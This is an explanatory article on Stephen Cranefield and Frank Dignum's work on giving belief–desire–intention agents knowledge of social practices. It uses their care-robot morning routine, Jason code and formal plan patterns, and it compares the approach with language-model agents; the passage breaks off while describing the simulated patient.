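# Stephen Cranefield and Frank Dignum on social practices for belief–desire–intention agents

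## BDI agents, social practices and the 2019 papers

A social practice is an accepted, routine way of doing something that people share, with its usual setting, skills and meaning. Morning coffee and going to work are examples. In 2019 Stephen Cranefield, of the University of Otago in New Zealand, and Frank Dignum, of Umeå University in Sweden, proposed that software agents that deal with people should be given knowledge of such practices and act on it. They focused on belief–desire–intention (BDI) agents, which are programs that choose what to do from explicit beliefs, goals (the desires) and adopted courses of action (the intentions), using plans their programmers wrote.

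Cranefield and Dignum (2019), in *Incorporating social practices in BDI agent systems*, describe software that lets a BDI agent recognise a social practice and use its own plans to play its part. Their example is a care robot for a disabled man who lives alone. The robot gets him up, sees to his coffee and pills, and then reads the newspaper aloud while he looks at the pictures. Both the robot and the man are programs in a simulation. The researchers want interaction to be flexible, scalable and robust. They take the idea of a social practice from sociology and remark that computer scientists had not used it widely.

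### How a BDI agent works

The BDI model began with the philosopher Michael Bratman, who described people as planning agents. They commit to plans and mostly stick to them instead of reweighing every option at each moment. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff later defined his concepts precisely in formal logic, and programmers built languages around them. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) traces this work to AgentSpeak, a family of agent programming languages, and to Jason, the open-source platform and language on which Cranefield and Dignum worked.

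Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, trace the terms "belief", "desire" and "intention" to folk psychology, the everyday way of explaining what people do. In the program, the terms name stored data. Beliefs are statements about the surroundings, the agent itself and other agents, and they can be incomplete or wrong. Desires are states of the world for the agent to bring about, and they may conflict. For example, a care robot can have the goals of charging its battery and cleaning a room at the same moment. Intentions are the desires the agent is actively pursuing, together with the plans now running for them, and they must be consistent with one another.

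In each cycle, a BDI agent updates its beliefs from sensor readings. It treats each new belief or goal as an event and finds the plans that the programmer wrote for that kind of event. It drops any plan whose conditions do not hold, given its current beliefs. It then adopts one of the remaining plans as an intention (in Jason, the first one in the program, unless the programmer arranges otherwise) and carries it out one step at a time, so that it can handle other events between steps. If a step is itself a goal, the agent searches for a plan for that goal in the same way.

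A Jason program contains some initial beliefs, rules for deriving further beliefs from them, and plans. This is one of the care robot's plans:

```
+!state(coffee, made)
   : resource(coffee_pods) & resource(coffee_pod_machine)
   <- makePodCoffee; .wait(state(coffee, made), 10000).
```

Under this plan, when the goal of having the coffee made arises, and there are coffee pods and a coffee pod machine, the agent makes pod coffee and then waits up to ten seconds for the coffee to be ready.

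The first line is the trigger. Its plus sign marks something new and its exclamation mark a goal, so the agent considers the plan when it acquires the goal of having coffee made. The second line, after the colon, is the condition, which the agent checks against its beliefs; the ampersand means "and". After the arrow comes the body, a sequence of steps separated by semicolons. `makePodCoffee` is an action in the simulated kitchen, while the dot in front of `.wait` marks a command built into Jason. Cranefield and Dignum chose the wait of 10,000 milliseconds for the simulation and note that a real robot would have to wait much longer.

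In Jason, a plan's condition and body are both optional. Besides actions, a body can include steps that add, delete or look up a belief, or set a subgoal. Names that begin with a capital letter are variables, as in the logic-programming language Prolog, and a condition can give them values. For instance, one of the robot's plans for waking the patient uses its condition to find a stored greeting, then passes the greeting to the action of talking to him.

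A second plan has the same trigger as the pod-coffee plan, but its condition requires only instant coffee. If the pods have run out, the pod plan fails the check and the robot makes instant. If both are in the cupboard, the robot makes pod coffee, only because the programmer listed that plan first. Cranefield and Dignum also put these two plans inside a ready-made Jason pattern that tries each alternative once until the goal is reached or every plan has failed, so the patient may still get coffee if the pod machine does not deliver in time. The goal of making coffee is usually part of a plan for a larger goal. In the robot's plan for serving coffee, the first step is the subgoal of having coffee made and the second is the action of serving it. A goal thus branches into the plans that could achieve it, those plans into their subgoals, and so on down to single actions. Programmers call this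 structure a goal-plan tree.

A BDI agent reacts quickly because it looks plans up instead of working them out. Agiollo and Omicini cite an argument by Rafael Bordini and colleagues that BDI agents are also robust, quick to develop in modules, intelligible and open to formal checking. But a BDI agent has only the plans somebody gave it. Cranefield and Dignum point out that, unlike a planning system with a model of actions and their effects, it cannot work out that a recipe is missing a step and supply it. Much of their design follows from this limitation. Readers in 2026 will have in mind a different kind of agent, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define in *Agentic Large Language Models* as a language model plus a "harness" of code that calls the model in a loop. The model generates each step as it goes, whereas a BDI agent selects steps from plans written in advance.

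### Social practice theory

The coffee plan doesn't include the fact that the man likes to be properly awake before anyone brings him a cup, or that a cold cup might hurt his feelings. People know such things about each other's routines without having to work them out, and social practice theory is the part of sociology that studies those routines. It grew out of the work of Pierre Bourdieu and Anthony Giddens in the 1970s. Cranefield and Dignum rely mainly on two later accounts, a 2002 article by Andreas Reckwitz and a 2012 book by Elizabeth Shove, Mika Pantzar and Matt Watson.

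Cranefield and Dignum follow Reckwitz in defining social practices as accepted, shared ways of doing things that depend on a context and on physical objects and have become routine over time. A practice is a pattern that each performance fills in a little differently. People recognise two meals as breakfast, for example, even though the movements are never exactly the same. People keep the pattern in existence by performing it, and they in turn use practices to sort the situations they meet and decide how to behave in them. This saves effort because so much of life repeats, such as daily meals, work from Monday to Friday and the weekly trip to the supermarket.

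Reckwitz and Shove, as Cranefield and Dignum summarise them, divide a practice into three parts: material, competence and meaning.

The material of morning coffee is everything physical that bears on it. This includes the coffee, coffee maker, cup and tray, as well as the room, its table and other furniture, the television, the radio and the newspaper if there is one. It also includes the bodies of the man, the robot and anyone else present.

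Competence is the skill and knowledge that the practice calls for. The robot can make and serve coffee, the man can drink it without help, and they can read the newspaper or watch television together. Cranefield and Dignum stretch the term somewhat by including what each party expects the other to do. The robot is expected to wake the man if he is still asleep, make the coffee and hand it to him, and both are expected to read the paper afterwards. They stress that these are expectations, not a protocol, and that either party may depart from them or meet them in whatever way seems best.

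Meaning covers the understandings, beliefs and emotions that go with the practice. Morning coffee may give the man a sense of well-being for the day ahead. If it arrives cold or weak, he may take that as a sign that the robot doesn't care how he is. Reading the newspaper together gives him information, entertainment and company. Cranefield and Dignum concede in the full paper that meaning is "rather vague" from a programmer's point of view, whereas material and competence are easier to describe precisely. A program can store lists of cups and skills, but it is much less clear how it should represent the man's feeling of being slighted.

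Dignum had already spent some years putting the theory into a form that software could use. Virginia Dignum and Frank Dignum (2015), in *Contextualized planning using social practices*, argued that practices should be central to an agent's deliberation, and sketched an architecture with a scenario from emergency management. They described a practice under four headings: context, meaning, expectations and activities. For the coffee routine, the expectations include a start at eight o'clock, a length of about 45 minutes, a rule that the robot should ask before making coffee, and an instruction to clean up if the man spills it. They also include the plan pattern, which gives the phases people expect and their order without fixing every action. Dignum (2018), in *Interactions as Social Practices*, made a first attempt to state the whole structure in dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about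 what holds after an action. Neither paper produced a BDI agent that could follow a practice, but the 2019 work did, using a small part of the structure, chiefly the plan pattern.

### The authors and the three versions of the work

Cranefield has long researched social rules for software. His 2006 seminar *Engineering social order in multi-agent systems* covered efforts to govern open systems of self-interested programs with the mechanisms that keep human society orderly. His publication list at the University of Otago includes work on detecting norms from observed behaviour and on group plans for BDI agents and, since 2024, several papers on norms, trust and cooperation with language models. Dignum leads a group that builds computational models of norms, values, practices and conventions. According to Umeå University's profile *Frank Dignum*, the models are used in social simulations of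 policy changes and natural disasters, and in chatbots with which medical students practise talking to patients. Umeå University's *Socially aware AI* gives the example of a care robot that should insist on a patient taking his medicine, but not while he is on the phone to his partner. Cranefield and Dignum had already worked together in 2017, when they published, with Michael Winikoff and Virginia Dignum, a method by which a BDI agent selects plans according to a user's values.

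Cranefield and Dignum's work on social practices exists in three versions with the same title, and the differences matter when checking a claim. The full paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv in March 2019. A three-page extended abstract followed in May in the proceedings of AAMAS, the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems, held in Montreal. In the abstract, they condense the argument and the mechanism, leave out the program listings and refer the reader to the full paper. They also say more bluntly than in the full paper that an active practice overrides the agent's own preferences among its plans.

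The third version began as a paper for EMAS, a workshop on engineering multi-agent systems held in Montreal on 13 and 14 May 2019. The text that Cranefield and Dignum brought to the workshop stays close to the full paper. They later revised it for the proceedings, *Engineering Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), edited by Dennis, Bordini and Lespérance (pages 109 to 126). The editors placed it in a part called "Social Awareness and Explainability", though explainability is the subject of a neighbouring chapter, on robots that answer why-questions, rather than this one. Springer published the e-book on 10 July 2020 and the paperback a day later, with 13 papers chosen from 20 submissions. Citations dated 2019 and 2020 may therefore refer to the same research.

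Only the Springer chapter has an evaluation section, in which Cranefield and Dignum report running the care robot with and without the social practice. In the earlier versions, they say only that the robot and the patient coordinate successfully. In the chapter, they also replace the full paper's formal definition of plan patterns with a description in words and omit the remark about the vagueness of meaning.

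## The argument for giving agents social practices

Cranefield and Dignum reach social practices by ruling out two simpler ways of managing an interaction. Their argument comes to this:

1. Fixed protocols, which lay down who does what and in which order, break when people depart from them.
2. Reasoning from scratch about the best response at every step does not scale.
3. Agents that deal with people therefore need something in between, and social practices provide it.

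Cranefield and Dignum accept protocols for interactions between programs, because programs follow them. But a care robot works for a long time in a home it does not control, with a man who does not follow protocols. When he does something the protocol leaves out, the interaction breaks down and he comes to trust the robot less. The second premise is that a robot that instead thought everything through afresh would have to weigh many factors at each step and plan for every reaction the man might have, because daily life is varied and changeable. They do not measure either problem.

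Even if both premises are true, they show only that an agent needs some middle way. An ordinary BDI agent already follows one by using ready-made plans, and the premises don't show why writing more of these plans wouldn't be enough.

Dignum (2022), in *Social Practices*, answers with the example of a father who drives his children to school. Suppose he is a BDI agent with two plans, which he tries in order. The first, for frosty mornings, is to start the car from an external power supply, get the children in and drive. The second, which has no condition, is to get the children in and drive. If he cannot attach the cable, the first plan fails, he falls back on the second, and the children end up in a car that will not start. If the programmer adds "no frost" as a condition of the second plan, the father has no plan left and stops.

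Dignum grants that adding plans would fix this, but each new condition multiplies the combinations to provide for, so ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations. He blames the use of a plan's condition for two purposes, identifying the situations the plan suits and stating what must be true for it to work. An agent with social practices first checks the context, which narrows down the plans, and then checks what each remaining plan requires.

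There is good reason to sort plans by context, but a programmer could do that without any sociology. The stronger argument for social practices is that they let an agent form expectations about other people. The father assumes that his children will fetch their school bags, because that is part of the morning routine, so he does not plan for everything they might do. He also knows to check for the bags before they leave.

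### Language models and the second premise

The second premise was easy to accept in 2019, when an agent that reasoned from scratch had to search through possible actions and their effects, which somebody had to list. A language model can make sense of an unexpected remark without such a list.

Liu, Vu and Liu (2026), in *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities*, built a companion robot that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to interpret what a resident wants. In a simulated care facility, they compared it with a keyword-matching program, giving each system nine requests ten times. The keyword program carried out all 30 plain commands, such as a request to go to the restroom, and the language model carried out 29. With indirect requests such as "I'm thirsty", the keyword program failed all 30 times and the model succeeded 28 times. When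 the speaker added to a request or changed it in a second sentence, the keyword program succeeded 14 times out of 30 and the model 27. Overall, the model succeeded in 84 of 90 trials and the keyword program in 44.

These results support the first premise and count against the second. The fixed rules failed when people spoke indirectly, while the model handled hints about thirst that nobody had listed in advance. But Liu and colleagues limited the model to five actions (escort the user, go to a place, alert staff, fetch something, stop) and to places on a verified map, and a check blocked unsuitable commands. Each trial also lasted only one or two remarks, so the results provide little evidence about routines that last a whole morning.

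Other researchers have combined a language model with a BDI agent. In *Controlled Yet Natural*, Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025) extended a simulation of a bullied child that volunteers for a Dutch children's helpline can practise with. The counsellor should take the conversation through five phases: building rapport, clarifying the child's story, setting a goal, working towards it and wrapping up. The BDI part tracks the child's beliefs and desires, and the child may leave if the counsellor skips ahead. In the new version, a small language model, Llama 3.2, matches the counsellor's words to a list of known intents, phrases the child's replies, and improvises when no listed intent fits.

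Thirty-seven people spent 15 minutes with this version and 15 with the old rule-based one, in random order, and 26 preferred the version with the language model. On a scale from −3 to 3, their attitude to the child averaged 0.86, against 0.13 for the rules alone. Engagement hardly differed (2.01 and 1.84). Replies took 15 to 25 seconds because of the server, and the researchers slowed the rule-based child to match. They conclude that a language model should work with a structured BDI system and not replace it. The researchers' five phases look much like a plan pattern, so this conclusion supports Cranefield and Dignum's argument. The experiment shows that the language model improved the BDI agent, but without a version that ran on a language model alone, it cannot show whether the model needed the BDI system.

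A rival middle way is for the agent to reason from scratch once and keep the result. In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (2025), Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues had language models write the plans that a BDI agent lacked, so that it could add them to its library. They tested this on a toy problem in which an agent with no plans had to find its way home on a grid while seeing only the neighbouring squares. It got home in all five runs with GPT-4.1, three with Claude 3.7, two with DeepSeek V3 and one with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models are far stronger, so the scores matter less than the design. The agent may wait several seconds for a new plan, but it does not have to wait again each time it uses that plan.

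The second premise, as Cranefield and Dignum state it, no longer holds. An agent can respond sensibly to a remark that nobody foresaw, without plans for every possible reaction. It may still be true that an agent in a long shared routine does better with an explicit record of the routine's phases. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that language-model agents told to plan in a certain way often abandoned the declared plan and reacted to whatever they had just observed. Scores for final success did not reveal this. In a morning routine, success depends partly on the order of events, since the man wants to be awake before his coffee arrives. *LLM-Enabled Social Agents* similarly argues that fluent language alone does not produce behaviour people can make social sense of. It proposes to ground such agents in defined roles, which are only one element of a social practice.

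### Norms, conventions and scripts

Computer scientists already had several ways of describing regular social behaviour, but Cranefield and Dignum argue that social practices differ from each of them.

A convention, such as driving on the left, benefits each person who follows it as long as the others do too. It specifies the action itself and makes coordination close to optimal, whereas a social practice makes coordination smoother but not necessarily optimal. For example, people who enter a room for a presentation and see chairs in rows sit down, although they could stand, as they often do outdoors.

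A norm is usually more specific than a social practice. The rule that a car must stop at a red light specifies exactly what to do and when, and even a vague norm like "drive carefully" needs translating into concrete ones before a driver can apply it. A practice sets up looser expectations, which cover some parts of a situation and leave the rest free. Dignum's practices contain norms, such as the one about asking before making coffee, so a norm is more a part of a practice than an alternative to it.

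Scripts come much closer to social practices. Cranefield and Dignum cite Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who proposed storing knowledge of familiar situations as frames with slots to fill. In their example, the practice of going to work includes the usual means of transport, the timing, the weather and the traffic. A person normally takes the car, but in exceptionally bad weather remains free to use the practice to reconsider, and might take a bus or a train or stay at home. They add that people extend and change practices by learning, that an agent fills the slots only as far as it needs to, and that practices give actions a social meaning.

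The difference between practices and scripts is mostly one of degree. The slots in Minsky's frames had default values that new information could replace, so a frame for going to work could also allow for snow. Learning is a real difference in the sociology but not yet in the software, because Dignum's formal work takes practices as "given and fixed". Cranefield and Dignum call practices "a kind of flexible script", and Dignum notes that a practice becomes a fixed protocol if its plan pattern spells out every action. The best-supported difference is that each phase of a practice has a purpose, which leaves the agent free to serve that purpose in another way.

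### The four blocks

Dignum adapted a list of elements from *Contextualized planning using social practices* and arranged them in four blocks so that a program could use the sociologists' three parts. Cranefield and Dignum fill in the blocks for the coffee routine as follows.

| Block | Element | In the coffee routine |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Roles | A care robot should be able to make coffee |
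| | Actors | The robot and the man |
| | Resources | Cups, coffee, trays, curtains, chairs |
| | Affordances (uses that things lend themselves to) | The bed can serve as a chair, a mug as a cup |
| | Places | Cups in the kitchen cupboard, the man in his chair or bed |
| Meaning | Purpose | Reading the paper informs and entertains the man |
| | Promotes (values) | Giving him coffee promotes caring |
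| | Counts-as | Reading the paper with him counts as entertaining him |
| Expectations | Plan patterns | First see that he is awake, then that he has coffee |
| | Norms | Ask before making coffee |
| | Strategies (responses that may come at any time) | If he falls asleep again, try to wake him |
| | Start condition | Eight o'clock |
| | Duration or end condition | About 45 minutes, until the coffee and the paper are finished |
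| Activities | Possible actions | Making coffee, opening curtains, reading the paper |
| | Requirements | The robot knows how to make coffee and read aloud |

Some of these elements help when things go wrong. In the school example, if the father's car does not start, he can look for something else with the same affordance and take his partner's car. The counts-as rules, an idea from the philosopher John Searle, link a physical act to its social significance. For example, filling out a ballot in a polling place counts as voting. An agent cannot observe entertainment or respect directly, but it can use such rules to infer them from acts it does observe. Dignum admits that such a concrete list may leave out features that some people consider crucial to the theory.

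### Plan patterns

For Cranefield and Dignum, the plan pattern is the core of a practice, because an agent plans its behaviour around it. They write the building block of a pattern as γφ. Here φ (phi) stands for the purpose of a phase, a state such as the man being awake, and γ (gamma) stands for any sequence of actions, some of which contribute to that purpose. A semicolon between blocks means "and then", an ampersand means "alongside", and a plus sign means "or". Dignum's 2018 version also had an asterisk for repetition, but the later papers drop it.

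In this notation the morning routine is

```
γ₁φ₁ ; (γ₂φ₂ & γ₃φ₃) ; γ₄φ₄
```

where φ₁ is that the man is awake, φ₂ that the coffee is served, φ₃ that the pills are taken and φ₄ that he is mentally stimulated. In words: do something that gets him awake; then see to both coffee and pills; then do something that stimulates his mind.

The robot could wake the man by opening the curtains or making a loud noise, since the formula doesn't specify how. If it opens the curtains, the purpose is only that he be awake, and the open curtains and lit room are side effects. The formula also doesn't require coffee to come before pills. The pattern as a whole must also achieve the purpose of the whole practice, and the end of one phase must trigger the next without anyone having to announce it.

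Dignum writes the school run as γ₁φ₁; ((γ₂φ₂; γ₃φ₃; γ₄φ₄) + γ₅φ₅), using a plus sign that the morning routine doesn't need. First the parents get the children and their bags ready. Then either a parent drives to the school, parks safely and lets the children out, or the children go to a neighbour who drives them.

A designer can choose how finely to divide the phases. Shorter phases leave the participants less freedom and bring the pattern closer to a protocol.

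### What the 2022 formalization adds

In 2018 Dignum left out parts of the logic for lack of space. The 2022 paper defines all the elements in a logic that combines actions with beliefs. It also distinguishes a practice from its instances. This morning's school run, for example, is an instance involving particular people and a particular car. School runs belong to one practice if they share roles, a plan pattern, norms and strategies, though their meanings may vary around a common core.

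Much of the formal structure depends on common belief. A group has a common belief when everyone in it believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. Dignum takes it as an axiom that when a practice is active, its participants commonly believe that it is. He also defines purpose through common belief, so waking the man is the purpose of opening the curtains if the participants commonly believe that whoever opens them in this routine wants him awake and expects the light to wake him. The move from one phase to the next depends on common belief too. Once the man is awake, everyone believes that the robot will turn to the coffee. This explains how two parties could coordinate without discussing what to do.

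Cranefield and Dignum write that the formalism "guarantees" this common belief. The guarantee holds only inside the logic, where the common belief is an assumption. A robot that correctly recognises the start of the morning routine cannot conclude that the man has recognised it too, because he may think it is Sunday, when he and the robot follow a different routine.

Dignum also defines three properties that a designer would want a practice to have. A practice is *feasible* if at least one sequence of actions leads from its start to its end along the plan pattern, and someone is able to perform each action in the circumstances. A robot that knows how to make coffee but has run out of it does not count as able. A practice is *normative* if the participants can carry it out without breaking any of its norms. It is *complete* if every social purpose in the pattern follows from some action, either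 directly or through a counts-as rule. In 2018 Dignum had a single property, "useful", which required feasibility, respect for the norms, and a strategy for every handover between participants.

People have little need for the first test. Human practices grow out of things people have done, so, as Dignum remarks, they are feasible by nature. A practice written for a robot has no such history, so the designer has to check that it is feasible.

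### Two objections

Dignum considers the objection that social practices are so complex that they are hard to obtain for real systems. He replies that in his experience it is "relatively simple" to get them from the intended users, who know their own practices and can describe them easily and precisely. Designers can also watch people perform a practice and, in formal organisations, consult written records. Once a system has a stock of general practices, it could learn new ones from them.

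The reply is plausible for some of the elements, since the man can surely say when he gets up and where the cups are. It is less convincing for meaning, because people often notice what a routine means to them only when somebody gets it wrong. Dignum reports no study of how well users do this, and says he has not yet specified a method for collecting practices.

Even a good description would go out of date, because Shove holds that people rework the know-how, meanings and purposes of a practice each time they perform it. Dignum accepts this but treats practices as fixed for simplicity because, he says, there is very little formal theory of how they emerge and change. He suggests adding probabilities so that sequences that have worked well become more likely, but he has not developed the idea. For now, a robot built on his definitions would keep following the routine that the man described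 on the first day.

Störzinger and Poljansek (2022), in *Robot Rulez!?*, raise a different worry about how such robots would change the practices themselves. They place practices between "maximally loose" and "maximally rigid" forms and argue that social robots may make loose ones too rigid. Suppose the man, left to himself, would switch from the newspaper to the radio over a few months. If a robot turns up every morning to read the paper with him, he may never switch.

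Cranefield and Dignum's account offers part of an answer, because either party may depart from the expectations and a plan pattern with long phases leaves plenty of room for variation. But this protects variation within the pattern, whereas Störzinger and Poljansek are concerned with whether the pattern itself can still change. A robot with a fixed pattern can tolerate the man's departures from it without ever treating them as the new routine. To treat them that way, it would have to learn, and it would then help decide what the practice becomes. *Robot Rulez!?* counts this as a problem too, because people would then have to recognise robots as co-authors of their practices, or even as persons.

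## How the program makes an agent follow a practice

Without a social practice, the care robot starts the man's day badly. Its programmers gave it three plans for waking him, in this order: talk to him, shake him, or open the curtains and let the light wake him. Talking has no effect on the simulated man, so the robot shakes him, which puts him in a bad mood. To stimulate his mind, it tries Mozart before the newspaper, and nothing in its plans puts coffee first.

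Listing the curtains first would stop the shaking. But Cranefield and Dignum argue that adjusting plans one at a time is not an easy way to coordinate activities or adapt them to the situation. For instance, the man may want to get up at a particular time when his family is due to visit. So they leave the plans unchanged and give the robot a separate description of the routine.

### The routine as five beliefs

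The first belief names the routine and gives the conditions under which it is active. The setting must be the home, and there must be coffee pods, a pod machine, pills and a newspaper subscription. The simulation's clock must also be below 1200, which stands for the end of the morning. Unlike the four-block description, the belief sets no earliest time.

The other four beliefs describe landmarks. A landmark is a state that the participants expect to reach before the next phase begins. This is the one for coffee:

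```
landmark(morningRoutine, cs, [pa],
   [action(robot, makePodCoffee)], state(coffee, served)).
```

Here `cs` is the landmark "coffee served", and `pa` is the landmark "patient awake", which has to come first. The next items are the expected action and who performs it, and the last is the landmark's purpose.

| Purpose | Comes after | Expected action |
|---|---|---|
| The man is awake | (nothing) | The robot opens the curtains |
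| The pills are taken | Awake | The man takes his pills |
| The coffee is served | Awake | The robot makes pod coffee |
| The man is mentally stimulated | Pills and coffee | Both read the newspaper |

The order is the same as in the formula for the plan pattern. Although the formula did not specify how the robot should wake the man, the program ties each landmark to a particular action. This makes the practice easier to program but less flexible.

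### The meta-deliberation plan

An ordinary BDI agent has no step in its cycle for working out which practice it is in. Cranefield and Dignum added this reasoning as a Jason plan for a goal called `metadeliberate`, which the agent has from the start. Meta-deliberation is an agent's reasoning about which of its own goals and plans should run. Cranefield and Dignum expect that rewriting part of Jason itself would make the reasoning run faster, but this takes detailed knowledge of the platform and makes new ideas slower to try out and share.

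Each time the plan runs, the agent does the following:

1. It collects the practices whose conditions all hold and which it has not yet completed, and selects the first. If there are none, it drops its belief that a practice is active.
2. If the selection is new, it suspends its own intentions for the purposes of that practice and activates the landmarks that have no predecessors.
3. It checks each landmark it is monitoring. If it now believes that the purpose holds, it records the landmark as complete.
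4. It waits 500 milliseconds and gives itself the same goal again.

The second step includes a suspension because the robot may already be trying to wake the man when the practice begins. Otherwise, it could be shaking him while it waited for the light to work. According to *Class suspend*, a page of Jason's documentation, a suspended goal stays stopped until the program explicitly resumes it. The agent also adds a temporary plan for each purpose, ahead of all its other plans for that goal, whose only step is to suspend the goal. If another part of the program then adds the goal of having the man awake, that goal is immediately suspended too. Goals unrelated to the practice, such as charging the battery or vacuuming, continue.

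When a landmark is complete, the agent marks any suspended intention for that landmark's purpose as successful and removes the temporary plan. It then activates every landmark whose predecessors are all complete. When no landmarks remain, it records the practice as complete.

The agent decides whether a landmark has been reached by checking the state of the world, not whether its own action has finished. If a ringing phone wakes the man, the landmark still counts as reached. The step of taking the pills depends on this check because the robot has no action to perform in it. The man takes the pills under his own plan, and the robot only watches for the result.

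This works as long as the robot can detect that a purpose holds. In the simulation, the software that models the home supplies such facts. A real robot might detect that a man is awake, but detecting that he is mentally stimulated would be much harder. Dignum's counts-as rules are meant for such inferences, but the program does not include them.

### From pod coffee to served coffee

Once the man is awake, the agent activates the coffee landmark. The practice specifies only that the robot makes pod coffee, which would leave the coffee in the machine. If the robot instead simply adopted the goal of having coffee served, Jason would select a plan at each level by its usual rule and might not select pod coffee. In this example it would, because the pod plan comes first, but for waking the man the same rule leads to talking and shaking.

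The agent therefore searches its goal-plan tree for a path that achieves the purpose and includes the expected action. It starts from the robot's only plan for serving coffee. Making pod coffee is not a step in that plan, but the plan has a subgoal of having the coffee made, so the search moves down to the plans for that subgoal. The first of them contains `makePodCoffee`. The agent records the path from the serving plan to the pod plan and follows it, making the coffee, waiting until it is ready and serving it.

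The practice determines which kind of coffee the robot makes, and the robot's own plan supplies the step that the practice leaves out. The description of a practice can therefore be short, and it should also work for a robot with a different serving plan, such as one that includes fetching a tray.

If the search finds no such path, the agent performs only the expected action. A robot without a serving plan would make the coffee but not serve it, so the landmark would never be complete.

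The search goes down only to a fixed depth, and it checks the conditions of plans only at the top level. Cranefield and Dignum limit the check because an agent generally cannot know what will be true by the time it reaches the lower plans. The pod plan is one level down, so the search accepts it without checking that there are any pods. This is harmless here because the practice is active only when there are pods, but in another practice the search could choose a plan that cannot work. In the 2019 listing, the program also runs the plan without checking its condition, though Cranefield and Dignum later added that check.

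### The metainterpreter

Jason has no command for pursuing a goal along a path chosen in advance. It also has no built-in support for actions that last for some time or that two agents perform together, and the morning routine needs both. Cranefield and Dignum added all three features with a metainterpreter, an interpreter written in the language it interprets. They adapted one that Michael Winikoff published for AgentSpeak in 2006. Cranefield's GitHub account, scranefield, lists the code and the meta-deliberation plan.

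The metainterpreter works through a list of steps in order. It hands simple steps, such as looking up a belief, to Jason. When a step is a goal, it fetches the plans for that goal as data and, if it has a path, runs the plan that the path specifies. In the listing as written, the metainterpreter runs that plan's steps without posting the goal to Jason in the normal way, so the robot can pursue a goal that its own temporary plan would otherwise suspend.

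For an action that takes time, the programmer supplies a condition for continuing. The metainterpreter repeats the action while the condition holds, then performs a matching stop action. For example, the agent keeps making pod coffee until the coffee is made.

A joint action takes time and has a list of participants. To read the newspaper with the man, the robot starts reading and the simulated home notifies him. He has a plan for joining in. The robot reads until he stops, or gives up after 20 units of simulated time if he has not started. The simulated home has to record when each of them is reading, because the action has its effect only while both are reading.

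In the program, the robot and the man read together because a third piece of software reports each one's actions to the other. A real robot would have to get that information by looking and listening. The program contains nothing like the common belief in Dignum's logic.

The 2019 listing of the metainterpreter also supports only two of Jason's many built-in commands, `.wait` and `.fail`, so a programmer whose plans use others has to add them.

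### If the curtains do not wake him

In the simulation, opening the curtains always wakes the man after a delay that Cranefield and Dignum fixed in the code. They do not discuss what would happen if he slept through it, as a real man might, so what follows is an inference from their listing and from Jason's documentation.

Without the practice, the robot would move on to another plan. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge explain in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns* (2006) that when a plan fails, Jason tries an alternative only if the programmer has written a plan for handling the failure. They devised the ready-made pattern that adds such a plan, and the robot uses that pattern to wake the man and to make coffee.

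With the practice active, the search selects the curtains plan. The robot opens the curtains and waits up to 30 seconds for the man to wake. If he doesn't wake in time, the wait fails under the rules in Jason's *Class wait*, and the curtains plan fails with it. The metainterpreter can try another plan after a failure only when it is choosing plans itself, so it has no alternative on a path chosen in advance. The failure plan from Hübner and colleagues' pattern does not help, because it responds when a goal posted to Jason fails, and the metainterpreter never posted this one. Any earlier attempt by the robot to wake the man is still suspended, and the temporary plan suspends any new attempt.

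The robot therefore stops trying to wake him. It still checks twice a second whether he is awake, but it never starts this landmark again, because it activates a landmark only when it selects the practice or completes an earlier landmark. The rest of the routine, including coffee and the newspaper, continues only if he wakes by himself or the light takes longer than 30 seconds to work.

Otherwise nothing changes until the clock reaches 1200 and the practice stops being relevant. The robot should then resume its suspended intentions and go back to talking and shaking, but even this is uncertain. In the full paper, Cranefield and Dignum write that another plan, which they do not show, handles a practice that becomes inactive. In the workshop text, they write only that such a plan "is needed".

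Making coffee has the same weakness. If the pod machine stalls, the robot on its own would make instant coffee instead, but the practice commits it to the pod plan, so the man gets no coffee. The practice makes the robot less robust in these two cases, although Cranefield and Dignum give robustness as one reason for using practices.

The fault lies in the program, not in the idea of a practice, and it looks easy to repair. The agent could return to its ordinary plans whenever the chosen path fails. *No Pizza for You*, published two years earlier by Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, had provided for this. Its agent also looks ahead through a goal-plan tree and settles on a path before it acts, but the paper specifies that if the path fails, the agent's recovery should not be bound by those earlier choices. The agent chooses a meal for an elderly user according to the user's values. The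 options are toast, a frozen meal, or pizza from either a local shop or a cheaper multinational company. The programmer marks each plan with its effects on four values (desire, health, wealth and sustainability), and a constraint solver looks for the combination of plans that best makes up for the values now falling short. It has to consider whole paths because the choices affect one another. For example, if the agent picks the local shop, the user can walk there in good weather, which is healthier than driving. The solver took about 0.23 seconds on this problem, which had 194 variables and 370 constraints. It chose the frozen meal when all four values were equally important and toast when wealth mattered above all else.

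### Other limits of the program

The program allows only one action per landmark, although Cranefield and Dignum's definition allows a sequence. If a designer lists two, the program prints a message that it does not support sequences yet.

The agent also always selects the first relevant practice. If the man had separate weekday and Sunday routines, and the conditions for both held, the robot would follow whichever came first in its list. The designer would have to write conditions that never overlap, which gets harder as the number of practices grows.

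Those conditions, which include the availability of pods and pills, have to hold throughout the routine because the agent rechecks them every time the meta-deliberation plan runs. As the listing is written, a robot that used its last pod and registered that none were left would abandon the routine before it got to the newspaper. The listing also has no step that clears the record of a completed practice. Unless other code clears it, the robot would follow the morning routine only on the first day.

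The program omits most of the four-block description of a practice. It has no norms, so the robot makes coffee without asking whether the man wants any. It has no strategies, so the robot does not try to wake him if he falls asleep again over the newspaper. It also has no representation of meaning, so the coffee landmark is complete once the coffee is served, even if the coffee is cold and the man takes offence.

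In the full paper, Cranefield and Dignum leave one further problem for later work. A plan for one landmark may contain a subgoal that was already the purpose of an earlier landmark. Suppose the robot's plan for reading the newspaper began with serving coffee. The man would already have had his coffee, so the robot should skip that step, but the program has no general way to detect this.

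## What the simulation and related systems show

In the Springer chapter, Cranefield and Dignum report testing the care robot with and without the morning routine, using a second Jason agent to play the man. With the routine, the man stayed in a good mood and read the newspaper for longer. The strength of this evidence depends on how they programmed the man's agent.

### The simulated man

Cranefield and Dignum describe only a few rules for his behaviour:

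- Talking does not wake him.
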